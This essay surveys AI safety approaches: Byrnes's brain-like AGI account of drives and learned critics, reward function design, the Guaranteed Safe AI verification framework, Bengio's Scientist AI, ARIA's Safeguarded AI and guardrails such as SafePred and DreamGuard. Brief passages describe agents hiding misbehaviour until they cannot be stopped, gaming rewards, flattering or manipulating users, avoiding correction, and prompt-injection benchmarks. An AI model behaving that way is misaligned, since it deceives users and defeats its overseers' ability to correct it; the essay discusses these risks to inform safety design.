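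In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety, 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its learning algorithms are innate, but it starts with no knowledge, and its early outputs are random. The *steering subsystem*, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules specified by the genome. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold, and another responds to undernourishment by creating hunger and rewarding the cortex for getting food. Squirrels and humans may have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts, while a human's rewards social status.

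Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a remarkable synthesis. The essay's author proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

Learned predictors connect the two subsystems. One, the critic, estimates how good or bad a thought is. Perhaps hundreds of smaller ones predict particular bodily reactions, such as salivation or a racing heart. The steering subsystem receives these predictions but has no access to the thought, so it can respond to predicted salivation without representing cake.

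Byrnes's own example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a cake he ate once and has wanted again ever since.

| Step | What happens when he considers ordering the cake | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The world model in the cortex produces a thought, "phone the bakery" | Learned |
| Scoring | The critic gives a high score, because the thought activates the concept of eating that cake. The salivation predictor barely responds, because the cake is days away | Learned |
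| Verdict | The steering subsystem combines the scores with the state of the body and issues a value for the thought | Written |
| Action | A positive value sustains the thought until he picks up the phone. A negative value discards it | Written |
| Correction | When he bites the cake, the steering subsystem computes a value from the taste, and the predictors adjust towards it | The taste rule is written, the adjusted predictors are learned |

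At the verdict step, the written code normally uses the critic's estimate to score a thought about a phone call, because a phone call has no taste and causes no pain. The code can also override that estimate. If Byrnes feels sick, for example, it lowers the score of any thought that includes even a faint prediction of eating, so he has to push himself to order a cake that he will enjoy next week.

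The correction step attaches a drive to a concept. The genome's rule covers only certain signals from the tongue. At the first bite, the reward was larger than the predictors had forecast, so they raised their scores for every concept active at the time, including "eating prinsesstårta". After that, the concept could motivate a plan even when no sugar was present.

*Social agency*, a critical essay from May 2026, doubts that the cake example involves planning of this general kind. It suggests instead that Byrnes has learned from other people to associate thoughts of food with ordering it. If so, a brain-like agent's behavior might depend more on whom it learns from and less on the planning that its drives direct.

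### A drive that comes before its concepts

Mice run away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird. The genome can't rely on the visual cortex to detect the shape, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons, if any, will represent a bird. Byrnes argues that this is why animals process their senses twice. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, whose wiring the genome does specify, so the genome can connect it directly to running away.

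An engineer who wants to write "lose 10 points for harming a human" has the same problem. When training starts, the world model holds random numbers, and nothing in it stands for a human. Months later it may hold millions of entries, each defined in terms of other entries, and the engineer doesn't know which of them mean "human" or "harm". In another post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects failures of specification to return in such systems because programmers must write reward functions in code rather than natural language.

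A drive to increase a company's bank balance is easy to code because the program can read the balance. A curiosity drive needs no concepts either, since the code can reward the agent for situations its world model predicts badly. Byrnes thinks designers could probably switch off the curiosity drive once the agent has learned that information is useful. He also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says no one knows how to implement it.

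Byrnes expects developers to include the drives that make an agent capable or profitable and to leave out human social drives. These don't seem necessary for intelligence. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. An agent without social drives would therefore not acquire them just by becoming more intelligent.

Evolution seems to have dealt with the missing concepts by starting with crude detectors. Newborn babies attend to faces and speech, which gives the cortex plenty of experience of people to learn from. Designers could do the same or train a classifier on human labels, as in the score model from Byrnes's critique of LeCun. Unlike evolution, they could also pause training, look for the concept inside the world model and connect the drive to it. But this connection, like a frozen readout of a latent state,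 might stop working as the agent learns.

### Sympathy and approval rewards

*Reward Function Design* is about finding rewards that produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. It cites human social instincts as apparent proof that such rewards exist. Byrnes thinks the relevant part of the human reward function is fairly simple. His two main candidates are sympathy reward, which makes other people's happiness rewarding and their suffering unpleasant, and approval reward, which makes it rewarding to be thought well of by other people.

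For sympathy, the code needs some sign of another person's feelings, and the predictors of the agent's own feelings could supply it. Suppose one predictor has learned to forecast the agent's own pain. A vivid thought of someone else in pain activates some of the same concepts, so the predictor responds a little to that thought too. The code also needs a signal that the thought is about a person, which it could get from another predictor trained with the crude face and voice detectors. A simplified version would compute

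sympathy reward = p · c · f,

where p runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the thought seems to concern a person, f is the predicted feeling (negative for pain), and c is the agent's attitude to that person. If a friend is in pain, with p = 1, c = 1 and f = −5, the agent loses 5 points. If an enemy is in pain, c = −1 and the agent gains 5. People do sometimes enjoy an enemy's misfortune, but a designer would presumably fix c at a positive number.

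Approval reward adds a factor a for how far the other person's feeling is directed at the agent:

approval reward = p · a · c · f.

The agent gets a positive reward when a friend is pleased with it and a negative reward when a friend is angry with it. Because the code reads the agent's thoughts, it can also respond when the agent only imagines what a friend would say. By contrast, a reward computed from camera footage of theft favours stealing where there are no cameras. Byrnes considers this difference important and credits approval reward with much of people's ordinary decency.

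Both rewards can fail. People can reduce the discomfort of sympathy by looking away from someone who is suffering or by no longer seeing them as fully human. The desire for approval can produce honesty, but also flattery and conformity, depending on whose approval the agent wants. A detector trained on faces and voices might respond to a chatbot as readily as to a person, and one commenter worries that an AI might feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

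A sympathy drive could be worth having, but designers can't tell from its record in humans how far they can rely on it in an AI. Humans grow up among people of roughly equal power, which may be part of why their social drives work as well as they do. Another commenter argued that an agent with human-like drives but far greater intelligence could come to hold quite different values through reflection.

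### Too little correction or too much

Even a good reward function doesn't settle how closely the agent's desires should follow it. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a point whenever its camera detects a worker giving a thumbs-up. After a few weeks, the robot might want workers to have what they need, or it might want to stand near them, because both coincided with the reward.

If the designers stop the learning at that point, a robot that wants to stand near workers will keep doing so even when the workers want to be left alone. Further learning would remove that mistaken desire, but the same updates would also teach the robot the loopholes in its reward function, because the critic would track more and more exactly what the code rewards. For example, if the robot got a point for passing a poster of a raised thumb, it would start to want posters.

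Humans seem to be somewhere in between, partly because they manage their own exposure to reward. Someone who refuses to try an addictive drug keeps their present desires by avoiding the experience that would change them. An AI that did the same could keep good desires despite a flawed reward function, but it might also avoid the experiences its designers meant to use to correct it.

Nobody can yet calculate the right amount of correction. Experiments could help, although a robot may behave differently outside the test. Byrnes thinks theory is needed first, to find an adjustable family of reward functions in which at least some settings lead to good agents, since tuning can't help if every setting is bad.

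For this reason Byrnes calls for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* predicts that AI developers will return to reinforcement-learning agents like those that mastered Go in the 2010s, and names LeCun, David Silver and Richard Sutton as others who expect this. A commenter on the post asked how the field would relate to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from human behaviour. Byrnes replied that the field should include it, along with curiosity drives and reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning.

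A reply under *Reward Function Design* distinguishes designing rewards from designing motivations. If programmers could write the motivation they want perfectly in code, they would have little reason to train an agent on it, because they could put the code straight into a planner. Reward function design is therefore for desires that nobody can write down directly. Designers write a simpler reward function and rely on learning to turn it into the desire they want.

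### Salt and the rat

The best evidence that a hard-coded drive can redirect learned behaviour comes from an experiment on appetite. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the cage wall, each with its own sound. One lever signalled that a tube would squirt extremely salty water into the rat's mouth, another signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

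After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although salt at this concentration had always tasted disgusting to them. Their response to the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Five days later, with their salt balance restored, the rats were partly repelled by the salt lever again, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

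The lever's learned value can't explain this, because every past experience of it was bad. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that the brain combines learned value with its present state at the moment the cue appears. Leaving out later rewards, the formula is

pull of the cue = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value and κ the influence of the present state. In the normal state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with r = −2 repels the rat. If κ rises to 20, the pull becomes −2 + 3 = +1. But a higher κ for every cue would have made the sugar lever more attractive too, so the brain must also register that this particular lever predicts salt.

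In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests that a predictor in the rat's learning subsystem forecasts imminent salt both before and after the injection, and that an innate rule in the steering subsystem treats that forecast as bad when the body has enough salt and as good when it doesn't. Robinson and Berridge also measured a marker of brain activity in separate rats. It increased most, by 1,700%, in the nucleus accumbens when the lever and the salt appetite occurred together. Byrnes places that region in the learning subsystem, so the measurements fit a combination of cue and bodily state but don't confirm that the rule is in the steering subsystem.

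The researchers changed an input to the rats' salt rule but not the rule itself, which evolution had set. The result shows that a built-in rule can give a learned cue a new value at once, if the animal already predicts what the rule responds to. It doesn't show that someone could rewrite the rule and get the same effect. It is also weak evidence about social drives, because no sense organ detects another person's welfare directly, as the tongue detects salt. A sympathy drive would have to rely on learned predictors, which might track something else.

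### Why an edited drive has to wait for learning

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes another rat experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, that seems to contradict the salt result. They let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have relieved their thirst. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty clearly preferred the lever.

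Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the kind of learning involved. Their rats responded to a cue that preceded the salt regardless of what they did, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action by remembering how good its result had been. Byrnes thinks the delay before the reward matters more. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the instant it withdrew, but a rat that pressed the sugar-water lever still had to walk to a compartment and open its flap. He proposes that predictions of specific outcomes, such as saltiness, fade within seconds or after a distraction, while the critic's general estimate of value works over much longer delays.

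An accidental finding supports him. Rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it eagerly when full, but they didn't open the flap to get the food. Rats perform both actions to get food, so the two differ in their distance from the food rather than in the type of learning involved. The flap may also have smelled of food, but a more systematic 1995 study again found that experience in the new bodily state mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

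In an agent built this way, an edited drive would act at once on outcomes a few seconds away. More distant plans would depend on the critic, which still holds estimates from before the edit. Suppose that knocking over a box used to earn a robot 10 points, and the designers change the reward to −10. If the critic moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, its estimate after n further boxes is

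V = −10 + 20 · 0.9ⁿ.

The robot has to knock over seven more boxes before the critic's estimate for doing so turns negative, and plans that lead up to knocking over a box may take longer to change. Imagining the event doesn't speed this up, because for imagined events the written code mostly returns the critic's own estimate.

If designers change a penalty into a reward, the critic may never be corrected, because the agent avoids the situations where it would receive the reward. A robot that has learned to avoid a loading bay won't discover that the bay is now safe unless something takes it there. Designers could retrain the critic on recorded or simulated episodes. Even then, the desire changes only as far as the retraining generalizes, and its effect on unfamiliar plans remains uncertain.

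### Rewards from the environment and the user

Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, hope that designers can correct the reward function as they go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable events in the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would choose and weight the measurements, and the user's feedback would train that network. If the agent began to do something harmful, signs of human concern would change the reward before the damage became large.

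Rewarding an agent for its user's satisfaction avoids having to write "human welfare" in code, because the program reads sensors and the user's responses. Such an agent can improve the user's life, but it can also get good reports through flattery, deception or pressure. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them obey or care about people.

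He also expects the usual way of debugging an agent to eventually fail catastrophically. Engineers run the agent, notice bad behaviour, adjust the reward and try again. That works while they can see what the agent does and stop it. A sufficiently capable agent could recognise that visible misbehaviour leads to a correction it doesn't want, and behave well until the engineers can no longer intervene.

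Delays in the critic's learning add to the problem. Suppose the fitness agent has learned to wake its user at five because early walks scored well. When the user complains, the network lowers the reward for early walks, but the critic's estimate for the wake-up call stays high until further training lowers it. The user can tolerate a few more early mornings, but repeating an irreversible action even once could be unacceptable.

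One commenter replying to Byrnes leaned towards thinking developers will have to solve much of this problem to reach extreme capabilities, because an agent that exploits its reward doesn't do the work. Companies therefore have a strong reason to fix failures their customers notice, but a weaker one to look for an agent that does the work well while hiding its other goals. Another commenter found the manipulated user unrealistic and thought the critic would more likely learn a complicated stand-in for reward that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations, which would be no easier for designers to correct.

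Silver and Sutton's proposal seems workable for a fitness assistant, since the assistant's mistakes are mostly visible and reversible. Byrnes's objection applies to agents capable enough to hide their mistakes or make them permanent, and the proposal contains no specific answer to it.

### Where a safety term would take effect

For a brain-like agent, the five questions have different answers for the written drives and for the critic they train.

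| Question | Written drives | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| Can one point to it? | Yes | To the network, but not to a particular desire inside it |
| Does it choose actions at run time? | Directly only for reflexes and outcomes a few seconds away | Yes, for most longer plans |
| Do its inputs have known meanings? | Yes for taste, heat or battery charge. For people, only if the detectors are right | Mostly not |
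| Can learned parts override it? | For longer plans, the critic usually outweighs it | The critic is itself a learned part |
| Can learning or the agent alter it? | Learning can't. The agent might, if it can reach the code | Learning alters it continually |

An impact penalty added to the drives works mainly as a training signal, so the agent's longer plans change only after the critic has learned from it. To get a faster effect, engineers could train a separate predictor for one outcome, such as a shelf falling over, and write a rule that rejects any thought for which the predicted chance of that outcome is above 1%. Because the rule is applied before the agent acts, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% would affect the next thought.

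In rats, such specific predictions seem to reach only a few seconds ahead. Byrnes thinks they reach further in humans, as when nausea makes it harder to order next week's cake, and designers could give an artificial agent longer-range predictors too. The agent would then resemble LeCun's planner with its trainable cost terms, and it would be just as exposed to errors out of distribution. The designers would also have to choose in advance which outcomes the agent learns to predict. The rats could revalue the salt lever overnight because they already predicted salt, but a rule about falling shelves would not work in an agent that never learned to predict them.

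## Specifying safety and verifying plans against a world model

A rule that rejects any thought with a predicted 1% chance of toppling a shelf still depends on the agent's own learned predictions. Some researchers would rather have separate software approve or reject each plan the agent proposes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a framework for such checks that would give mathematical guarantees. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

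They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system. Evaluators studied ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. Byrnes's worry about agents that hide their misbehaviour applies to tests too.

### The three parts and their grades

The framework has three parts: a world model, a *specification* that states formally which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier*. The verifier uses the world model to check a plan or policy against the specification, and returns a certificate, a proof or bound that other people can check.

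For the warehouse robot, the specification might be that it never comes within a metre of a person. The world model would cover the layout of the aisles, the robot's brakes and how fast people walk. The AI proposes a route, and the robot drives it only if the verifier can show that the route meets the specification. Without the world model, the verifier could check only properties of the commands themselves, such as whether they stay below a speed limit.

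The AI that proposes the route can be an uninterpretable neural network, because the certificate is about the route. The AI can also find the proof, which may take enormous effort. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so the gate can require the AI to submit one with every plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked.

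| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
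| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
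| 6 | | Comprehensive hand-written rules | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The three scales are independent, so a Level 4 specification isn't comparable to a Level 4 world model. Strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8 or higher. The latent world models in JEPA planners are at Level 1. Engineers can write a model of an aircraft's controls by hand, but probably not one of an economy. A single system can combine models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

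Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots and for the security of medical devices. It also helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than of each component. Nobody can state formally what a correct pedestrian detector does, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

It is far harder to verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because the designers would need a model of everything the advice might lead to. They could forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A Level 4 specification avoids some of this work by using a neural network to determine what counts as harm, so it has the same weakness as a guardrail cost that relies on a learned detector.

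### Acceptable outcomes without a ranking

A specification of the simplest kind is a set S of acceptable outcomes together with a tolerance δ. A plan a passes under the world model M if

P(the outcome is not in S | a, M) ≤ δ.

Unlike a utility function, this doesn't score the outcomes within S. The robot's shifts, scored with the earlier penalty of five crates for each close pass, show the difference.

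| Outcome of a shift | Specification | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 crates, no close pass | Acceptable | 10 |
| 8 crates, no close pass | Acceptable | 8 |
| Robot stays parked | Acceptable | 0 |
| 10 crates, one close pass | Unacceptable | 5 |
| 20 crates, one close pass | Unacceptable | 15 |

Unlike the utility function, the specification doesn't require someone to decide how many crates a close pass is worth. But it also doesn't distinguish a productive shift from one the robot spends parked, so something else has to choose among the acceptable plans.

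If a designer rewrote the specification as a utility function that is 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for the rest, an agent maximising it would always try to make an acceptable outcome more likely. Even at a 99.99% chance, it would prefer 99.999%, and it might lock the staff out of the building to get there. If the specification instead accepts every plan whose risk of an unacceptable outcome is below a tolerance δ, the agent gains nothing by reducing the risk further. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with no upper limit on how well a system can satisfy them. Someone must still choose δ, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to public deliberation.

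A specification requires fewer judgements than a utility function, but it can express some requirements that reward functions typically can't. It can require events to happen in a certain order ("the robot doesn't enter the bay until someone has unlocked it") or compare an outcome with what would have happened otherwise ("harm is no more likely than if the robot had stayed parked").

The boundary of S still has to be accurate. If the rule requires one metre of clearance, a planner whose objective is to deliver crates will pass people at 1.01 metres. A proxy for harm is as exploitable as Byrnes's score model.

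### What a certificate covers

A certificate supports the claim that, if the world model is right, the chance that the plan violates the specification within a stated number of steps is at most p. It doesn't establish that the model matches the warehouse, that the specification captures what people mean by safety, or that the robot runs the software the verifier checked. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

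Suppose a verifier certifies that the chance of harm is at most one in a million at each step, and the robot takes 10,000 steps. The chance of any harm is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose there is also a chance ε = 0.001 at each step that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this case. If a proof shows that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, one should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here that is

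0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

A run of 10,000 steps has a 99.995% chance of including at least one model error, and the certificate doesn't cover steps where the model is wrong. Adding the 1% certified risk gives a total above 100%, so the bound no longer limits the risk of harm. This doesn't make harm almost certain, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.

| Steps | Harm allowed by the certificate | Chance of a model error, ε = 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a model error, ε = 1 in 1,000,000 |
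|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.995% | 1% |

A stronger proof would hardly help here, because lowering the certified risk to one in a billion would reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point. The effort should go into improving the world model.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but model errors are often correlated. If there is a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong throughout the shift, and otherwise it is right throughout, the error rate per step is still 0.1%, but the chance of any error during the shift is also only 0.1%. An error rate measured on ordinary routes may also be lower than the rate on the routes that a planner's search selects.

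Verifying ten steps at a time doesn't reduce the total risk by itself, because 10,000 steps still require a thousand short plans. A monitor can reduce it by comparing observations with the model between plans and stopping the robot when they don't match. The framework's design for a self-driving car includes such a monitor and a backup controller that has to meet only a smaller core specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the agenda, likes runtime monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits.

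### Whether anyone can model people well enough

In an essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well enough for a strong guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, conceding that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

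They also reply that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They further argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That inference seems too quick. A verifier needs a model that people can trust for every plan the AI might submit, whereas the AI's own model only has to be accurate for the plan it has chosen, and may be unreadable.

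Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, gives a better answer. A model can be *sound* without being exact. Everything a sound model implies is true, even if it leaves much open. Her example is a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It doesn't predict the exact temperature, but it is enough to prove that something that melts at 60 degrees will stay solid.

The same idea works for people in the warehouse. Suppose a person stands six metres from the robot's route, the robot needs two seconds to pass, and the model assumes only that nobody moves faster than two metres a second. The person can move at most four metres in that time, so at least two metres will remain between them and the robot. The verifier can therefore certify the one-metre rule without predicting where the person will go. If passing takes three seconds, the person could reach the route. A sound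 model has to include that possibility, so the verifier must reject the plan, even though the person would probably have stayed where they were.

It is much less clear that this works for conversation. Ammann presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that may be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with directly. A critic asked her how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all. When the behaviour is walking, a limit on how fast people can move keeps that set small, but no comparable limit applies to how people react to a sentence. A set broad enough to be complete would include someone who responds to a harmless remark by doing something dangerous, so no remark could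 pass verification. With a narrower set, the proof would depend on a psychological theory, and a persuasive AI might find the exceptions to it.

The designers could instead restrict the AI to outputs whose effects they can bound, such as software or machine settings. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gate would only check that the requested sequence is on the list. Verification is then easy because people have already judged which sequences are safe, but the method works only where someone can write such a list. The same critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain possible under such restrictions, and the answer determines whether the approach can compete with unrestricted AI.

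### Estimating harm instead of proving safety

Where no proof is available, a gate can use an estimate. Bengio has proposed an AI for this purpose, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as non-agentic, meaning that it explains observations and doesn't act in the world to imitate or please people. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions using those theories. Researchers could use it directly or as a guardrail on an AI agent. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

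As a guardrail, Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the gate blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. If the system holds several theories T, each with a probability given the data D, the estimate for action a is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | a, T), summed over the theories.

For example, a robot proposes to move a drum of cleaning fluid. The leading theory, with a probability of 95%, is that the drum is sealed, in which case moving it causes harm once in 10,000 times. The other theory is that the drum leaks, in which case the chance of harm is 2%. The estimate is then

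0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

A gate with a threshold of 0.1% would block the action. If the gate used only the leading theory, under which the risk is 0.01%, it would let the robot go ahead. Using several theories therefore makes the system more cautious where its knowledge is limited.

This estimate is weaker than a certificate. Nobody can compute the exact sum over all possible theories, so the system has to approximate it with neural networks. More computing power should reduce the error, but its size at any given moment may be unknown. If none of the theories includes the real cause of harm, the estimate may be far too low however long the system computes.

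The threshold also applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a risk just under 0.1%, would cause about ten harmful events on average. To keep the total risk below 1%, the designers would have to lower the threshold to one in a million. They would also need a vast number of comparable cases to check whether estimates that small are accurate.

Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own, but the gate uses an explicit definition of harm and an explicit threshold, so Bengio's position is closer to LeCun's than it may appear. In February 2026, LeCun said that AI should have explicit goals, and Bengio answered that he opposes implicit ones. Both statements are objections to a system whose aims are whatever training happened to produce. But the two designs differ on whether the component that understands the world best should also choose the actions.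 LeCun's planner chooses them by minimising a written cost, whereas Bengio would have a separate predictor judge actions that another system proposes.

Training a network only to predict doesn't guarantee that it has no implicit goals, so someone would still have to test whether it skews its answers to influence what people do with them.

### ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework's paper was drafted, later called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration project. He also complained that its supporters discuss closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. A defender replied that less than a year had passed since the paper and that several funded projects would test the agenda.

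Many of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to run frontier AI through a gatekeeper in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. Success would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

ARIA has since changed the plan substantially. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper and moved the money into tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the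 hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis for the programme in May 2026, and writes there that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely (*Safeguarded AI*).

The programme now has two parts and is due to end in late 2027. One part is an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA lists more than 20 teams working on the underlying theory, including how to represent a neural network and an uncertain environment in the same formal language. The other part funds applications. On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they verify.

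HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a strong precedent for this work. It put formally verified components, such as the core of an operating system, into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the components held up under sustained attack. But writing the proofs by hand becomes very expensive as systems grow, and Ammann expects AI to change that. She also points out that as AI takes over the proofs, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those carefully.

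The change of plan partly supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. Verified software is a closed setting in which the model describes a program, its inputs and what an attacker can do. Success there would make a gate harder to break into but would give little evidence that anyone can certify the plans of a general-purpose agent.

### Guardrails that predict and block

Less ambitious systems are already used with AI agents that operate computers. They predict the consequences of an action, check them against rules and block the action if the risk is too high. However, they rely on a learned score instead of a proof.

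*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the Python version for a whole computer while setting up a Python project. This irreversibly breaks other services that depend on the old version, even though the step looks harmless. The paper's guardrail, SafePred, asks a language model to predict the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effects, and to list which written safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score, and the action goes ahead only if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

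In tests with an agent based on GPT-4o, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies. On OS-Harm, a set of tasks with harmful temptations and hidden malicious instructions, the share rose from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. A language model judged compliance. The agent also completed more tasks, because the explanations helped it find a safe way forward.

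*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a small network that keeps a latent state summarizing what the agent has done. The network predicts the latent state after the proposed action and derives two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that has built up over many steps. The guardrail then passes, holds or blocks the action. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took at least seven seconds in the same tests. Lin and colleagues measured the shares of unsafe and safe action sequences that each guardrail flagged.

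| Benchmark | SafePred: unsafe flagged | SafePred: false alarms | DreamGuard: unsafe flagged | DreamGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 37.0% | 44.4% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 33.5% | 5.1% | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| ASB | 37.5% | 1.2% | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 14.7% | 30.8% | 77.2% | 9.8% |

SafePred's results look much worse here than in its own paper, partly because the measures differ. Chen and colleagues counted every task that ended in compliance, including the many in which the agent would have complied anyway, while Lin and colleagues counted only unsafe sequences. Lin's team also had an interest in the comparison, and they trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, where it does best. Even so, a compliance rate of 99% on one benchmark is weak evidence of how many unsafe actions a guardrail will catch on another.

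DreamGuard's thresholds have a statistical basis, but only for limiting false alarms. The researchers ran the guardrail on safe sequences and set each threshold so that only a chosen fraction would exceed it. This doesn't limit how many unsafe sequences the guardrail misses. The limit on false alarms also holds only for similar data. With the thresholds from SafetyDrift, the false alarm rate on AgentDojo rose to 29.4%.

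Of 1,000 runs like those in AgentDojo in which an agent would otherwise go wrong, DreamGuard would miss about 230. That is a useful reduction, but nowhere near the one-in-a-million risk a certificate might guarantee. On the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues, both guardrails combine a black-box world model with a verifier whose reliability is supported by tests.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the specification. In GRACE, the proposed architecture, a moral module uses explicit logic to derive which kinds of action are permissible, an agent of any design chooses a specific action, and a guard enforces the limits. The main example is a therapy chatbot. If a patient hints at self-harm, the module might require the chatbot to assess the risk, and the chatbot would choose the words. When the chatbot gets a case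 wrong, a human adviser or a committee states what it should have done and why, and the module adds that reason to its rules.

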